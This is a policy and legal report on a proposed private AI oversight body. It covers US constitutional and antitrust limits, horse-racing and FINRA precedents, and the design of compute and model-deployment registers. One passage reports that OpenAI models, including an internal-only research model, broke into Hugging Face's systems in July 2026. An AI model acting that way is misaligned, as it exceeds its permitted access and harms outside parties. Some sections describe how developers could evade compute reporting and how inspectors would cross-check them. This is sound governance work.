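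The body could also test its own inspectors by planting known errors, with a developer's consent, in training records or safety results. If inspectors found 40 of 50 planted errors, the body could estimate that they catch about 80% of errors of that kind, with a plausible range of roughly two-thirds to nine-tenths. This works best for the narrow job of checking figures on chips, training runs and deployments, which have correct answers. It would not work for dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test for, because staff would not know what to plant.

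## Which constitutional and antitrust limits apply in the United States?

Congress can give a private body a large role in regulating AI if a government agency controls that body. Courts now agree that the agency must be able to change the body's rules. They disagree about how closely the agency must supervise the body's investigations and penalties, and by August 2026 that dispute had reached the Supreme Court. Antitrust law is a bigger problem for voluntary schemes such as the planned Standards Authority, because no government agency supervises what their members agree to.

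### The coal cases

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make federal law and the president the power to carry it out. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may not exercise either power unless an agency has real authority over it.

The private nondelegation doctrine comes mainly from two disputes over coal. A 1935 law made wage and hour agreements binding on every mine once the largest producers and a majority of miners accepted them. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck this down because it let some companies regulate their competitors. Congress then had local boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this system in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) explains that the boards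 worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance" and that the commission decided the prices.

A court applying the private nondelegation doctrine today first asks whether the body is private, since different rules apply to government bodies. It then asks whether the body exercises government power, for example by punishing companies that never agreed to its authority. If it does, a government agency must be able to approve, reject or change what the body does.

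A voluntary AI body would largely avoid the second question. For that reason, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* calls compulsory participation "the constitutional hinge." It suggests starting with a voluntary body and notes that Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organization until 1983.

### Conflicting rulings on horse racing

HISA's original statute failed the test because the FTC could not overrule HISA's policy choices. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, for example, the FTC replied that it had no power to question HISA's view. After Congress let the FTC rewrite the rules, the courts split over whether HISA's enforcement powers passed the test.

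| Date | Court | Challenge to HISA's rulemaking | Challenge to HISA's enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Fifth Circuit | Succeeded | Not decided |
| March 2023 | Sixth Circuit | Failed | Failed |
| July 2024 | Fifth Circuit | Failed | Succeeded |
| September 2024 | Eighth Circuit | Failed | Failed |
| June 2025 | Supreme Court | Sent all three cases back | Sent all three cases back |
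| December 2025 | Sixth Circuit | Failed | Failed |
| June 2026 | Fifth Circuit | Failed | Succeeded |

The Supreme Court told the three appeals courts to reconsider their rulings in light of its decision on telephone subsidies, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Two reached the same results as before, and the Eighth Circuit had not ruled again by late August 2026.

Judge Duncan wrote for the Fifth Circuit in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026) that HISA can investigate, search, charge and fine people before the FTC has any say. In one case, HISA's investigators searched a veterinarian's trailer and found two buckets of a substance that HISA had banned two weeks earlier. The veterinarian had forgotten they were there, but HISA fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. An FTC judge upheld the decision, and the commission declined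 to review it.

In the Fifth Circuit's view, hearing appeals from HISA's decisions does not put the FTC in charge of enforcement. Duncan compared HISA to a group of car enthusiasts whom a city allows to stop and ticket speeding drivers. The enthusiasts would be enforcing the law even if the police later reviewed every fine. Some people also settle before the FTC sees their case, and HISA's statute lets it sue for an injunction, a court order to stop a violation, without involving the FTC.

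The Sixth Circuit thought the FTC had enough control over HISA because it can make rules for HISA's investigations and reconsider any penalty from scratch. The Department of Justice defends that view with the example of a jockey accused of whipping a horse too often. HISA watches a video of the race and imposes a penalty, but the FTC can watch the same video and reach its own decision, so in practice HISA has only made a recommendation. The department argues that one valid use of this kind is enough, because a court should strike down a law as a whole only if every use of it would be unconstitutional.

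In December 2025 the FTC also approved a rule that requires HISA to get the FTC's permission before issuing a subpoena or filing a civil enforcement suit. HISA says it has never done either. In the Fifth Circuit's view, this kind of fix fails because an agency cannot use a rule to change a division of powers that Congress wrote into the statute.

HISA and the government asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. No ruling had resolved the conflict by early December.

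Congress could avoid most of this dispute by writing the agency's control over enforcement into an AI statute. Exercising that control would take little of the agency's time, because a body with a dozen members might open only a few cases a year. HISA, by comparison, had issued 3,307 enforcement rulings by June 2026. Congress should plan for the Fifth Circuit's stricter view even if other courts reject it, because a developer based in Texas could sue there.

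Duncan also listed powers that the SEC has over FINRA but the FTC lacks over HISA. The SEC can investigate brokers itself, enforce FINRA's rules, take away FINRA's enforcement role and remove its directors for cause. The Fifth Circuit did not decide whether these powers make FINRA constitutional, but they are the obvious ones to give the agency that oversees an AI monitoring body.

### Levies and expulsions

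In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court considered a levy that a private nonprofit helps run. Telephone companies pay the levy into a fund that subsidizes service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate each quarter, using the nonprofit's financial projections.

The Court upheld the arrangement. The nonprofit makes no policy and is, in the Court's words, "just doing arithmetic." The FCC appoints its board, approves its budget, and sets the rules it must follow. Anyone who objects to one of the nonprofit's decisions can ask the FCC for a fresh review.

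An AI body that set its own budget and decided how to divide the cost among companies would be exercising discretion, so the agency would need power to revise the budget and the formula before they had to pay. The statute would not need to fix a rate. The Court thought it enough that Congress had told the FCC to collect what was "sufficient" for purposes the law described, and it rejected the challengers' argument that Congress must cap the amount the FCC can raise. Thomas's minimum and maximum charges are therefore a sensible control on spending, but the Constitution does not require them.

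*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) concerned expulsion, the heaviest penalty a self-regulatory organization can impose. FINRA accused Alpine, a brokerage, of violating a FINRA order to stop certain practices, and began a fast-track case to expel it. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it. The federal appeals court in Washington let the hearing continue but barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The ruling was preliminary, and the court based it on finding that Alpine was likely to win this part of its case.

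The court was concerned that Alpine would be out of business before any government official had considered the merits. The same argument would apply to a developer if the AI body suspended its only product.

The agency itself could order an emergency suspension of a model too dangerous to leave in use during the review. The Supreme Court allowed something similar in another horse-racing case, *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), in which New York had suspended a trainer after his horse tested positive for a drug. The state could suspend him before a hearing, but it had to hold one promptly afterward.

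### Who appoints and removes the people in charge

The Constitution's Appointments Clause determines who appoints people who hold significant power in the federal government. The president must nominate the most senior officers, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress can let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint more junior officers.

These rules apply only if the body is part of the government. Under a 1995 Supreme Court decision about Amtrak, a corporation counts as part of the government if a special law created it to serve government goals and the government keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The Fifth Circuit held that HISA is private under this test, so the government does not have to appoint its directors.

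Congress therefore has to satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine if it creates a private body like HISA, or follow the rules on appointment and removal if it creates a body like the PCAOB, whose members the SEC appoints.

Thomas's July plan fits the private model, but its suggestion that Congress might name the first independent governors carries a risk. If a court later treated the body as part of the government, those appointments would be invalid, because Congress cannot choose executive officers itself. Thomas's alternative, a selection committee, would be safer for a private body, provided the government did not control the committee.

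In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the PCAOB's structure left the president with too little control. The SEC could remove Board members only for serious misconduct, and the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. The Court struck down the Board members' protection and left the rest of the PCAOB intact, so the SEC has since been able to remove Board members at will.

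President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without cause. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for him six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect commissioners from such firings, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026). The decision directly covers only the FTC, but FindLaw notes that its reasoning puts similar protections at many other commissions in doubt. The Federal Reserve may be an exception. In a separate, narrow ruling, the Court held that the administration had not given a Fed official a chance to answer the charges against her, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

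A president who can fire the supervising agency's leaders can influence every decision the agency makes about the AI body. This makes the body easier to defend in court, because an elected official is ultimately responsible for it, but it also makes political interference easier.

Thomas's remedy is to let only the board remove its own members, but HISA has the same rule, and the Fifth Circuit counted it as evidence that the FTC lacks control. A compromise would follow FINRA's model and let the agency remove a governor only for cause, such as misconduct or neglect, after a hearing. That would protect a governor who merely disagreed with the administration.

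### Fines and juries

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil lawsuits. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not use its own judges to fine a hedge fund manager for fraud. A fine is meant to punish, and people could sue for fraud in ordinary courts long before the SEC existed, so the manager had a right to a jury.

*Atlas Roofing* (1977) allows an agency to impose fines without a jury for violations of workplace safety rules that had no equivalent in traditional lawsuits. *Jarkesy* narrowed that case without overruling it. A fine for filing a compute report late looks more like the fines in *Atlas Roofing*, while a fine for deliberately falsifying the report looks more like the fraud penalties in *Jarkesy*.

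How the jury right applies to fines from a private body is less clear. *Between Contract and Command* (2026) examines the question for FINRA. Calling the monitoring body private would do little to protect its fines from a jury-right challenge, because the law would require developers to join. Congress could avoid the problem by letting developers refuse to pay a fine. The agency would then have to sue in federal court, where the developer could ask for a jury. Most companies would probably still settle, since a public trial would expose their records.

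### When a data demand counts as a government search

The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches generally do not apply to private organizations, but a private search can count as the government's if officials require or encourage it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal regulations. The Court included tests that the regulations permitted but did not require, partly because the government had encouraged them and wanted the results.

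Courts have usually treated FINRA's demands as private action, not government action. In a 2002 case, a federal appeals court let FINRA's predecessor question brokers during a criminal investigation because prosecutors had not prompted its questions. An AI monitoring body is more likely to count as a government investigator, since the law would require developers to join and the body would pass evidence of national security threats to federal agencies.

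That would affect how the body collects data but would not stop it from doing so. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. Surprise inspections without that chance are lawful in a few closely regulated businesses, such as mining and gun dealing, but courts might not add AI to the list.

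The legal risk also depends on the type of data. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that would have required Airbnb to turn over detailed records about its hosts every month. A requirement to submit monthly records on chatbot users would be open to the same challenge. Reports on a developer's own chips and training runs would be much easier to defend, because they are narrower and contain no customer information.

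### Would a FINRA for AI survive?

In *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, argues that the case for delegating AI regulation to private experts is serious but incomplete. Besides the usual arguments about expertise and speed, he notes that other countries may be more willing to accept an independent evaluator than one run by the US government. He adds that private regulators have repeatedly failed and run into constitutional trouble, which their supporters may underrate. This account is based on the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

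In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026), who also wrote the Cato Institute essay discussed in earlier sections, proposes more government control for more coercive tasks. Private organizations could do research, set standards, test models and carry out audits. A mixed body could issue provisional certificates under criteria the government had published. Blocking a model, imposing penalties and compelling disclosure of information would each require an agency decision or prompt review.

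The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, rejects the model entirely. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA itself violates the Appointments Clause because its officials enforce federal law alongside the SEC without having been appointed as the Constitution requires. Morgan adds that Congress could not cure the problem by supervising an AI body more closely, because "the presidency can't be privatized." The foundation made the same Appointments Clause argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

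Current precedent is against Morgan's argument. The Appointments Clause covers government officers, and even the Fifth Circuit, which struck down HISA's enforcement powers, held that HISA's directors are private. The Supreme Court could change the test, though. It showed in *Slaughter* that it will overrule an old precedent to strengthen presidential control.

Thomas answers the constitutional objection by having the agency approve every rule and share enforcement. Agency approval of the rules should satisfy every appeals court that has ruled on HISA's amended statute. The enforcement plan is less secure. In a passage that Morgan quotes, Thomas writes of the rules that the body "enforces them directly, subject to appeal to the supervisor," which is close to the arrangement the Fifth Circuit rejected. Thomas would leave suspensions and large fines to the agency, but the body could still open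 investigations and impose smaller penalties on its own.

Morgan's objection also weakens as the agency makes more of the decisions, because the body's staff would be advising rather than using government power. A body that only collected figures on chips, incidents and deployments could work this way without much delay. Its staff would check the reports, and the agency would decide what to do about a false one. Blocking releases is much harder to fit into an advisory role, because the agency would need enough technical knowledge to disagree with the body's advice.

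### Why safety agreements can break antitrust law

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Suppose three developers agree to test every new model for 90 days before releasing it. Their customers wait longer for better models, and no developer has to worry that the other two will release one first. A customer could sue and recover three times its losses.

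A good motive does not excuse an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. The developers would therefore have to show that their agreement helped competition overall, perhaps by giving customers reliable information about which models were safe.

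Writing standards carries a further risk. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down plastic pipe, which they argued was a fire hazard. The Supreme Court held that they had no immunity from an antitrust suit, even though many governments routinely adopted the standard as law. Developers of closed models who voted for a standard that open-weight models could not meet would be in a similar position.

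For this reason, *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats antitrust as the main legal constraint on self-regulation and recommends strict limits on what companies share. A developer that reports its chips in confidence to a monitoring body's staff runs little risk. If competitors could see the report, they could use it to predict the developer's next release and adjust their own plans.

Chatbot subscribers brought such a case on September 18, 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must include more than similar statements. It needs facts that suggest an actual agreement, because competitors can reach the same view independently. Hassabis would give the Standards Body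 the power to coordinate a slowdown, and a written plan to do so would supply that missing evidence.

### How supervised bodies gain protection

The securities laws contain no general antitrust exemption for self-regulation, so the courts decided case by case when it was exempt. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas dealer, without telling him why or giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court allowed his antitrust suit because no agency could review that decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court exempted the exchanges' fixed commissions from antitrust law, though they were plainly price-fixing, because the SEC had the power to supervise them and had used it.

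An AI body might receive the same treatment, but its members would have to wait years for the courts to decide. Congress could instead protect them from the start by exempting from antitrust law anything the agency had ordered or approved. The exemption should not cover agreements on prices, customers or wages.

Voluntary groups have weaker options. A 2004 law limits the damages that a standards organization must pay if it has notified the government of its work, but the law does not protect participating companies. The Justice Department can also tell companies in writing that it does not plan to challenge a particular project, though customers could still sue. A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act offers more protection. It gives companies a defense for actions they take under the agreement if the government has approved and supervises it.

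The companies disagree about how much protection they need. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work does not need to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Guidance would be enough for routine work such as sharing test methods, but it would not stop a private lawsuit like the subscribers', and it is a poor basis for an agreement to delay releases.

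### Clauses a statute would need

An AI statute that could withstand these challenges would include the following:

1. **Rules.** No rule takes effect until the supervising agency approves it. The agency can change or repeal any rule and can write its own.
2. **Investigations.** The agency approves a yearly inspection plan and every formal investigation outside it. It can take over or close any case, and only the agency can go to court.
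3. **Penalties.** Fines, suspensions and expulsions wait for agency review, with a fixed deadline. The agency can suspend a model immediately in an emergency if it holds a hearing within days.
4. **Control of the body.** The agency can withdraw the body's powers or replace it, and can remove a governor for cause.
5. **Appointments.** Neither Congress nor the agency chooses a majority of the governors. The president appoints the agency's head, with Senate approval, and can remove that person.
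6. **Levy.** The statute states what the levy pays for and who owes it. The agency can revise the budget and the formula before any bill goes out.
7. **Juries.** A developer can refuse to pay a fine and have a federal jury hear the case.
8. **Records.** A developer can challenge a demand before a neutral official without risking a penalty. Requests for identifiable customer records need a court order.
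9. **Antitrust.** Companies are exempt when they follow an order or agreement that the agency has approved. Only the agency can order an industry-wide slowdown.
10. **Fallback.** If a court strikes down one of the body's powers, that power passes to the agency and the rest of the statute stays in force.

The second and third clauses would slow the body down most. The fallback clause would be useful only if the agency had enough technical staff to take over the work, so Congress would have to fund some of that staff from the beginning.

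## How could the body track computing power and model deployments?

The body could keep a register of advanced chips and large training runs, and another of deployed models. Each would help check the other, because a large training run should produce a model, and a model in heavy use needs chips. Training compute is fairly easy to estimate, and the EU has required developers of the most advanced models to report it since August 2025. Internal deployments are harder to track because they leave few visible signs outside the company.

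### Two estimates of one training run

A language model trains on text broken into short pieces called tokens. Each parameter, one of the learned numbers in the model, takes part in about six operations per token: two to predict the next token and four to work out how to correct the model. This gives a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^26 operations (6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13). Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for them the formula should count only the active parameters.

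The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × top speed per chip × utilization

The chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they reach only a share of their top speed, called utilization. Nvidia's H100 chip has a top speed of about 989 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. At 40% utilization, it performs about 400 trillion operations a second. If 29,000 of these chips run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), they perform about 10^26 operations, which matches the first estimate.

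The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers use either method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^25 operations for a run that used 1.04 × 10^26. An AI body with a threshold of 10^26 could miss that run, so it should require reports starting at about half that level.

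### Why the developer and the data center should both report

The developer knows how many parameters and tokens it used, and the data center's owner knows how many chips the job occupied and for how long. If each reports separately, the body can compare the developer's total computation with the most those chips could have performed in that time, much as the Consolidated Audit Trail compares reports from two brokers.

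In the example, 29,000 H100s could perform at most 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, so an accurate report implies utilization of about 40%. If the developer reported only 5 × 10^25 operations, the implied utilization would be 20%, low enough to justify a request for the logs. The explanation could be innocent, such as breakdowns or idle chips, or the developer might have left out part of the run.

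Now suppose the developer's report is correct but the data center lists only 5,000 chips. Those chips would have had to run at more than twice their top speed. Even in a less precise 8-bit format, in which H100s are about twice as fast, they would need 119% utilization. Either the data center omitted some chips or part of the training happened elsewhere. The body could not have detected the problem from the developer's report alone.

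The check is weaker when a company such as Google or Meta trains models in its own data centers, because both reports come from the same company. Chip makers' sales records and electricity bills could provide outside evidence. With servers and cooling, 29,000 H100s draw roughly 40 megawatts. But an electricity bill cannot show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would still need the job logs.

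### Reporting rules so far

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "systemic risk." The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The guidelines expect developers to estimate the total before the main training run starts, because they have to reserve the chips in advance. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission decides.

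The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand information and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission still prefers to start with informal talks. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

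In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have created a fuller register. Companies would have had to give quarterly notice of any training run above 10^26 operations and any computing cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second, and to report their plans for the next six months. After each notice, the department would have sent the company questions about training, security and safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

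The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies, which would together spend 5,000 hours a year complying. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as a proposal that November. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, and the department never finalized the rule.

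| Law or proposal | Compute threshold | Regular report on compute? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | A notice for each model | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | No, but developers must register | Signed December 2025 |
| US proposal of 2024 | 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 a second | Every quarter | Abandoned |

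Under the American proposal, a developer could have trained a reportable model on a cluster that was not itself reportable. A cluster had to reach 10^20 operations a second to count, which takes between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s, depending on the number format. The 29,000 chips in the earlier example fall short of that, but they could train a model above the training threshold in 100 days. The developer would have had to report the run, but the department would have had no separate record of the chips to compare it with.

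### What the compute register would contain

A threshold of 10^19 operations a second would close most of that gap. That is about 10,000 H100s, which would take more than nine months to reach 10^26 operations at 40% utilization. The body could collect the following reports, and the supervising agency would adjust the thresholds.

| What to report | Who reports it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chips by type, owner and site, for clusters above 10^19 operations a second | Data center owners | Every quarter |
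| Planned training runs above 5 × 10^25 operations | Developers | Before the run starts |
| Final compute, with dates, sites, parameters and tokens | Developers | Two weeks after the run ends |
| Chips and hours used by each of those runs | Data center owners and cloud companies | Every quarter |
| Customers renting the equivalent of 3,000 H100s or more for a full quarter | Cloud companies | Every quarter |
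| Large sales of advanced chips | Chip makers and resellers | Every quarter |

The cloud report would reveal a developer that split a training run among several providers. At 40% utilization, 3,000 H100s perform a little over 9 × 10^24 operations in a quarter. A developer would have to spread a 10^26-operation run across at least eleven cloud companies to complete it in a quarter without appearing in the register. The developer could also rent through subsidiaries, so cloud companies would need to identify a customer's parent company.

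Most of these reports would come from companies that do not develop frontier models. The statute would therefore have to give the body power over data center owners, cloud companies and chip sellers. FINRA, by contrast, cannot compel outsiders to answer. Under Thomas's July plan, compute providers would already pay the levy, so the body would at least know who they are.

Inspectors could check the chip list by choosing serial numbers at random and asking to see the chips. If 5% of the listed chips were missing, a sample of 100 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. To find unlisted chips, inspectors would choose racks at random and look for their chips on the list. Sampling would not uncover a data center that nobody had reported, which is why the sales records matter.

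### Tracking chips abroad and foreign cloud customers

American proposals for tracking chips come mostly from export control, where the main worry is smuggling to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method measures how long a signal takes to travel from a trusted server to the chip and back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip with a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server. By December 2025 Nvidia had built optional software for estimating which country a chip is in.

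Rules on cloud customers have also moved slowly. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report those who trained certain powerful models. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that foreign customers use over the internet.

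In March 2026 the administration withdrew a planned chip export rule, and a former official told Freifeld (2026) that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views within the administration. An AI body should not wait for the administration to agree on export policy. Domestic registration needs no new tracking technology, since the owner of an American data center can list its chips and let inspectors in. Location checks would be more useful for American developers' foreign subsidiaries, where inspectors may have no right of entry.

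### Where training compute misleads

Training compute measures how much calculation went into a model, which is only loosely linked to what the model can do. The formula for estimating training compute also works best for ordinary training on text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from a score, and it may generate far more text than it trains on, using about two operations per parameter for each token generated.

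Suppose the trillion-parameter model generates 20 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on 5 trillion of them. Generating the attempts takes 4 × 10^25 operations, and training on them takes another 3 × 10^25. A developer that reported only the original training on text would leave out about 40% of the total. The Commission's guidelines count all computation that contributes to a model's abilities, including computation used to generate private training data that the developer later discards. They exclude safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate models used for scoring.

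Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent" model, creates a bigger gap because the guidelines do not count the compute used to train the parent. For example, a model with 100 billion active parameters might train on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of them generated by a trillion-parameter parent. Its counted compute would be about 8 × 10^24 operations, below even the EU's threshold, although it may have picked up many of the parent's abilities. A register can address this by requiring every entry to name the parent model, so that the supervising agency could decide whether the smaller model needs the same tests.

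A developer can also make a model more useful after training by letting it work longer on each problem or by running thousands of copies at once. Neither adds to training compute. The number of chips gives a rough idea of how much of this a company could do, which is a good reason to register chips as well as training runs.

Better algorithms also make any fixed threshold less reliable. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2026 could be matched in 2029 by one that took only 1.25 × 10^25. A system with a 10^26 threshold would not cover the newer model, even though it would be just as dangerous.

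### Who should update the threshold?

Europe has the opposite problem for now. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold. The Commission can do so without a new law, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note had listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. But the Commission had not committed to a change, so the power to update a threshold is not enough on its own.

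California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. This protects companies from sudden changes but could leave the threshold out of date for years.

Thomas has the supervising agency set the threshold and the industry body advise it, which is the better arrangement for an industry with so few companies. The Washington Examiner also warns that setting the threshold matters more when a regulator begins with only a handful of labs. Congress could require the agency to review the threshold every year and publish its decision with reasons, even if it changes nothing.

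The statute should also set separate thresholds for reporting and for expensive duties such as safety tests. Reporting a training run costs little, so the reporting threshold can stay low when the testing threshold changes. The agency would then have data on models just below the testing threshold, which it needs to judge whether that threshold is in the right place. The agency should also be able to designate a particular model because of its abilities, as the Commission can.

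### A register of models in use

Developers change their models constantly, so the body has to decide what counts as one model. The Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large initial training run as the same model throughout its life. A register could follow that approach, with one main entry per initial run and a dated version under it for each release. The entry would include:

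- the developer, the parent model if there is one, and a link to the training run in the compute register
- a hash of each version's weights
- the date of first use, inside the company and outside it
- how people reach the model, such as through an app, a cloud service or a download
- the approximate number of users and the main kinds of work
- the tools and permissions the model has, such as the ability to run code or spend money
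- the safety tests for each version, with their results

The last two items should go to the body in confidence, along with the usage figures. The public could see the rest, apart from entries for internal models. A partly public register would not be unusual, since EU law requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets.

The hard part is deciding which updates need new tests. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that threshold is 3.3 × 10^25, more than three times the amount that makes a new model "systemic".

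That rule would miss most important updates to a frontier model. A developer can give a model new abilities with a short round of reinforcement learning or by connecting it to new tools. The body could require new tests when an update adds more than 5% to the training compute, gives the model a new kind of permission or raises its score on a standard test by a set amount. The 5% would be a guess at first, and the body could revise it by comparing updates above and below that level.

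### Models that never leave the developer

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, as Andrš notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026). A register limited to public releases would not have included that model.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why internal models can be riskier than the versions customers use. Developers often remove safeguards to make a model more useful to their researchers, and they may let it read private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems.

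California's and New York's laws both cover developers' internal use of their models. California's act requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The state receives this summary in confidence, without the underlying test data. Kwon and Casper point out that neither state can independently verify what it receives. Some duties depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively," which the laws do not define. New York's registration requirement identifies the developers but not their internal models.

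European law is less clear. The AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its "own use," but it exempts systems built and used only for scientific research and development. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four legal arguments for covering internal models and tests them against objections, including the research exemption. A developer that uses a model to write code for its next model could claim that the work is research.

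An American statute could avoid this argument by defining internal deployment as any use inside the company, including research, other than testing the model itself. The developer would have to register a model within, say, seven days of first deploying it internally. The entry would list the safeguards the developer had removed and the systems the model could change.

Updates on internal models need a different schedule, because these models may change continuously without a formal release. The developer could file a snapshot every month and notify the body immediately whenever it gave a model a major new permission.

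To find unregistered models, the body could compare the two registers. Suppose a developer holds 200,000 chips. Its reports show that 70,000 are training models, 60,000 are serving customers and 20,000 are running registered internal models. Inspectors would ask about the other 50,000. Some would be idle or running experiments, and the job logs should show which. This comparison would work better for a model that runs as thousands of copies every day than for one that a small team tries for a week. Employees could report the second kind, so the statute should protect those who do from retaliation. California protects some employees who report risks, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's act.

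### China's register of public AI services

China has the largest working register of AI deployments. Since August 2023, companies have had to file a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China if it is offered to the Chinese public and could influence public opinion. The company first assesses the service itself. A 2024 technical standard called for testers to draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and for at least 90% of the answers to be acceptable. The provincial office then reviews the filing and passes it to the national regulator.

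By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services, 238 of them that year. Local offices had registered another 105 apps and features that ran on a model already on file. The regulator publishes the name of each service, its provider and its filing number, and apps must display which filed model they use. An American register could copy this two-level system. The developer would file the technical details once, and companies that build products on the model would only need to cite its filing number.

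Judging by these numbers, a regulator can process hundreds of entries a year, far more than a dozen frontier developers would produce. But the Chinese system is closer to a license than a register, because a service that needs to file cannot launch until the regulator accepts its filing. Much of the review concerns political content. The system also excludes models that a company uses only internally, so it is no guide to tracking them, which would be the hardest part of an American register.

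### Models that anyone can download

A developer can register an open-weight model when it releases the weights, but it cannot report who uses them afterward. The companies that host the model for others would have to supply that information. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that many American startups and larger companies use Chinese open-weight models, and that the US government's voluntary review program apparently leaves out open-weight models.

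Thomas would put the legal duty on American companies that deploy open-weight models, because a foreign developer that gives its model away has no reason to comply. The supervising agency would test the models at public expense and keep a registry of those that passed. If a model failed, whoever submitted it could propose a fix and pay for another test. Companies could deploy only registered models and would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards or increase its dangerous abilities.

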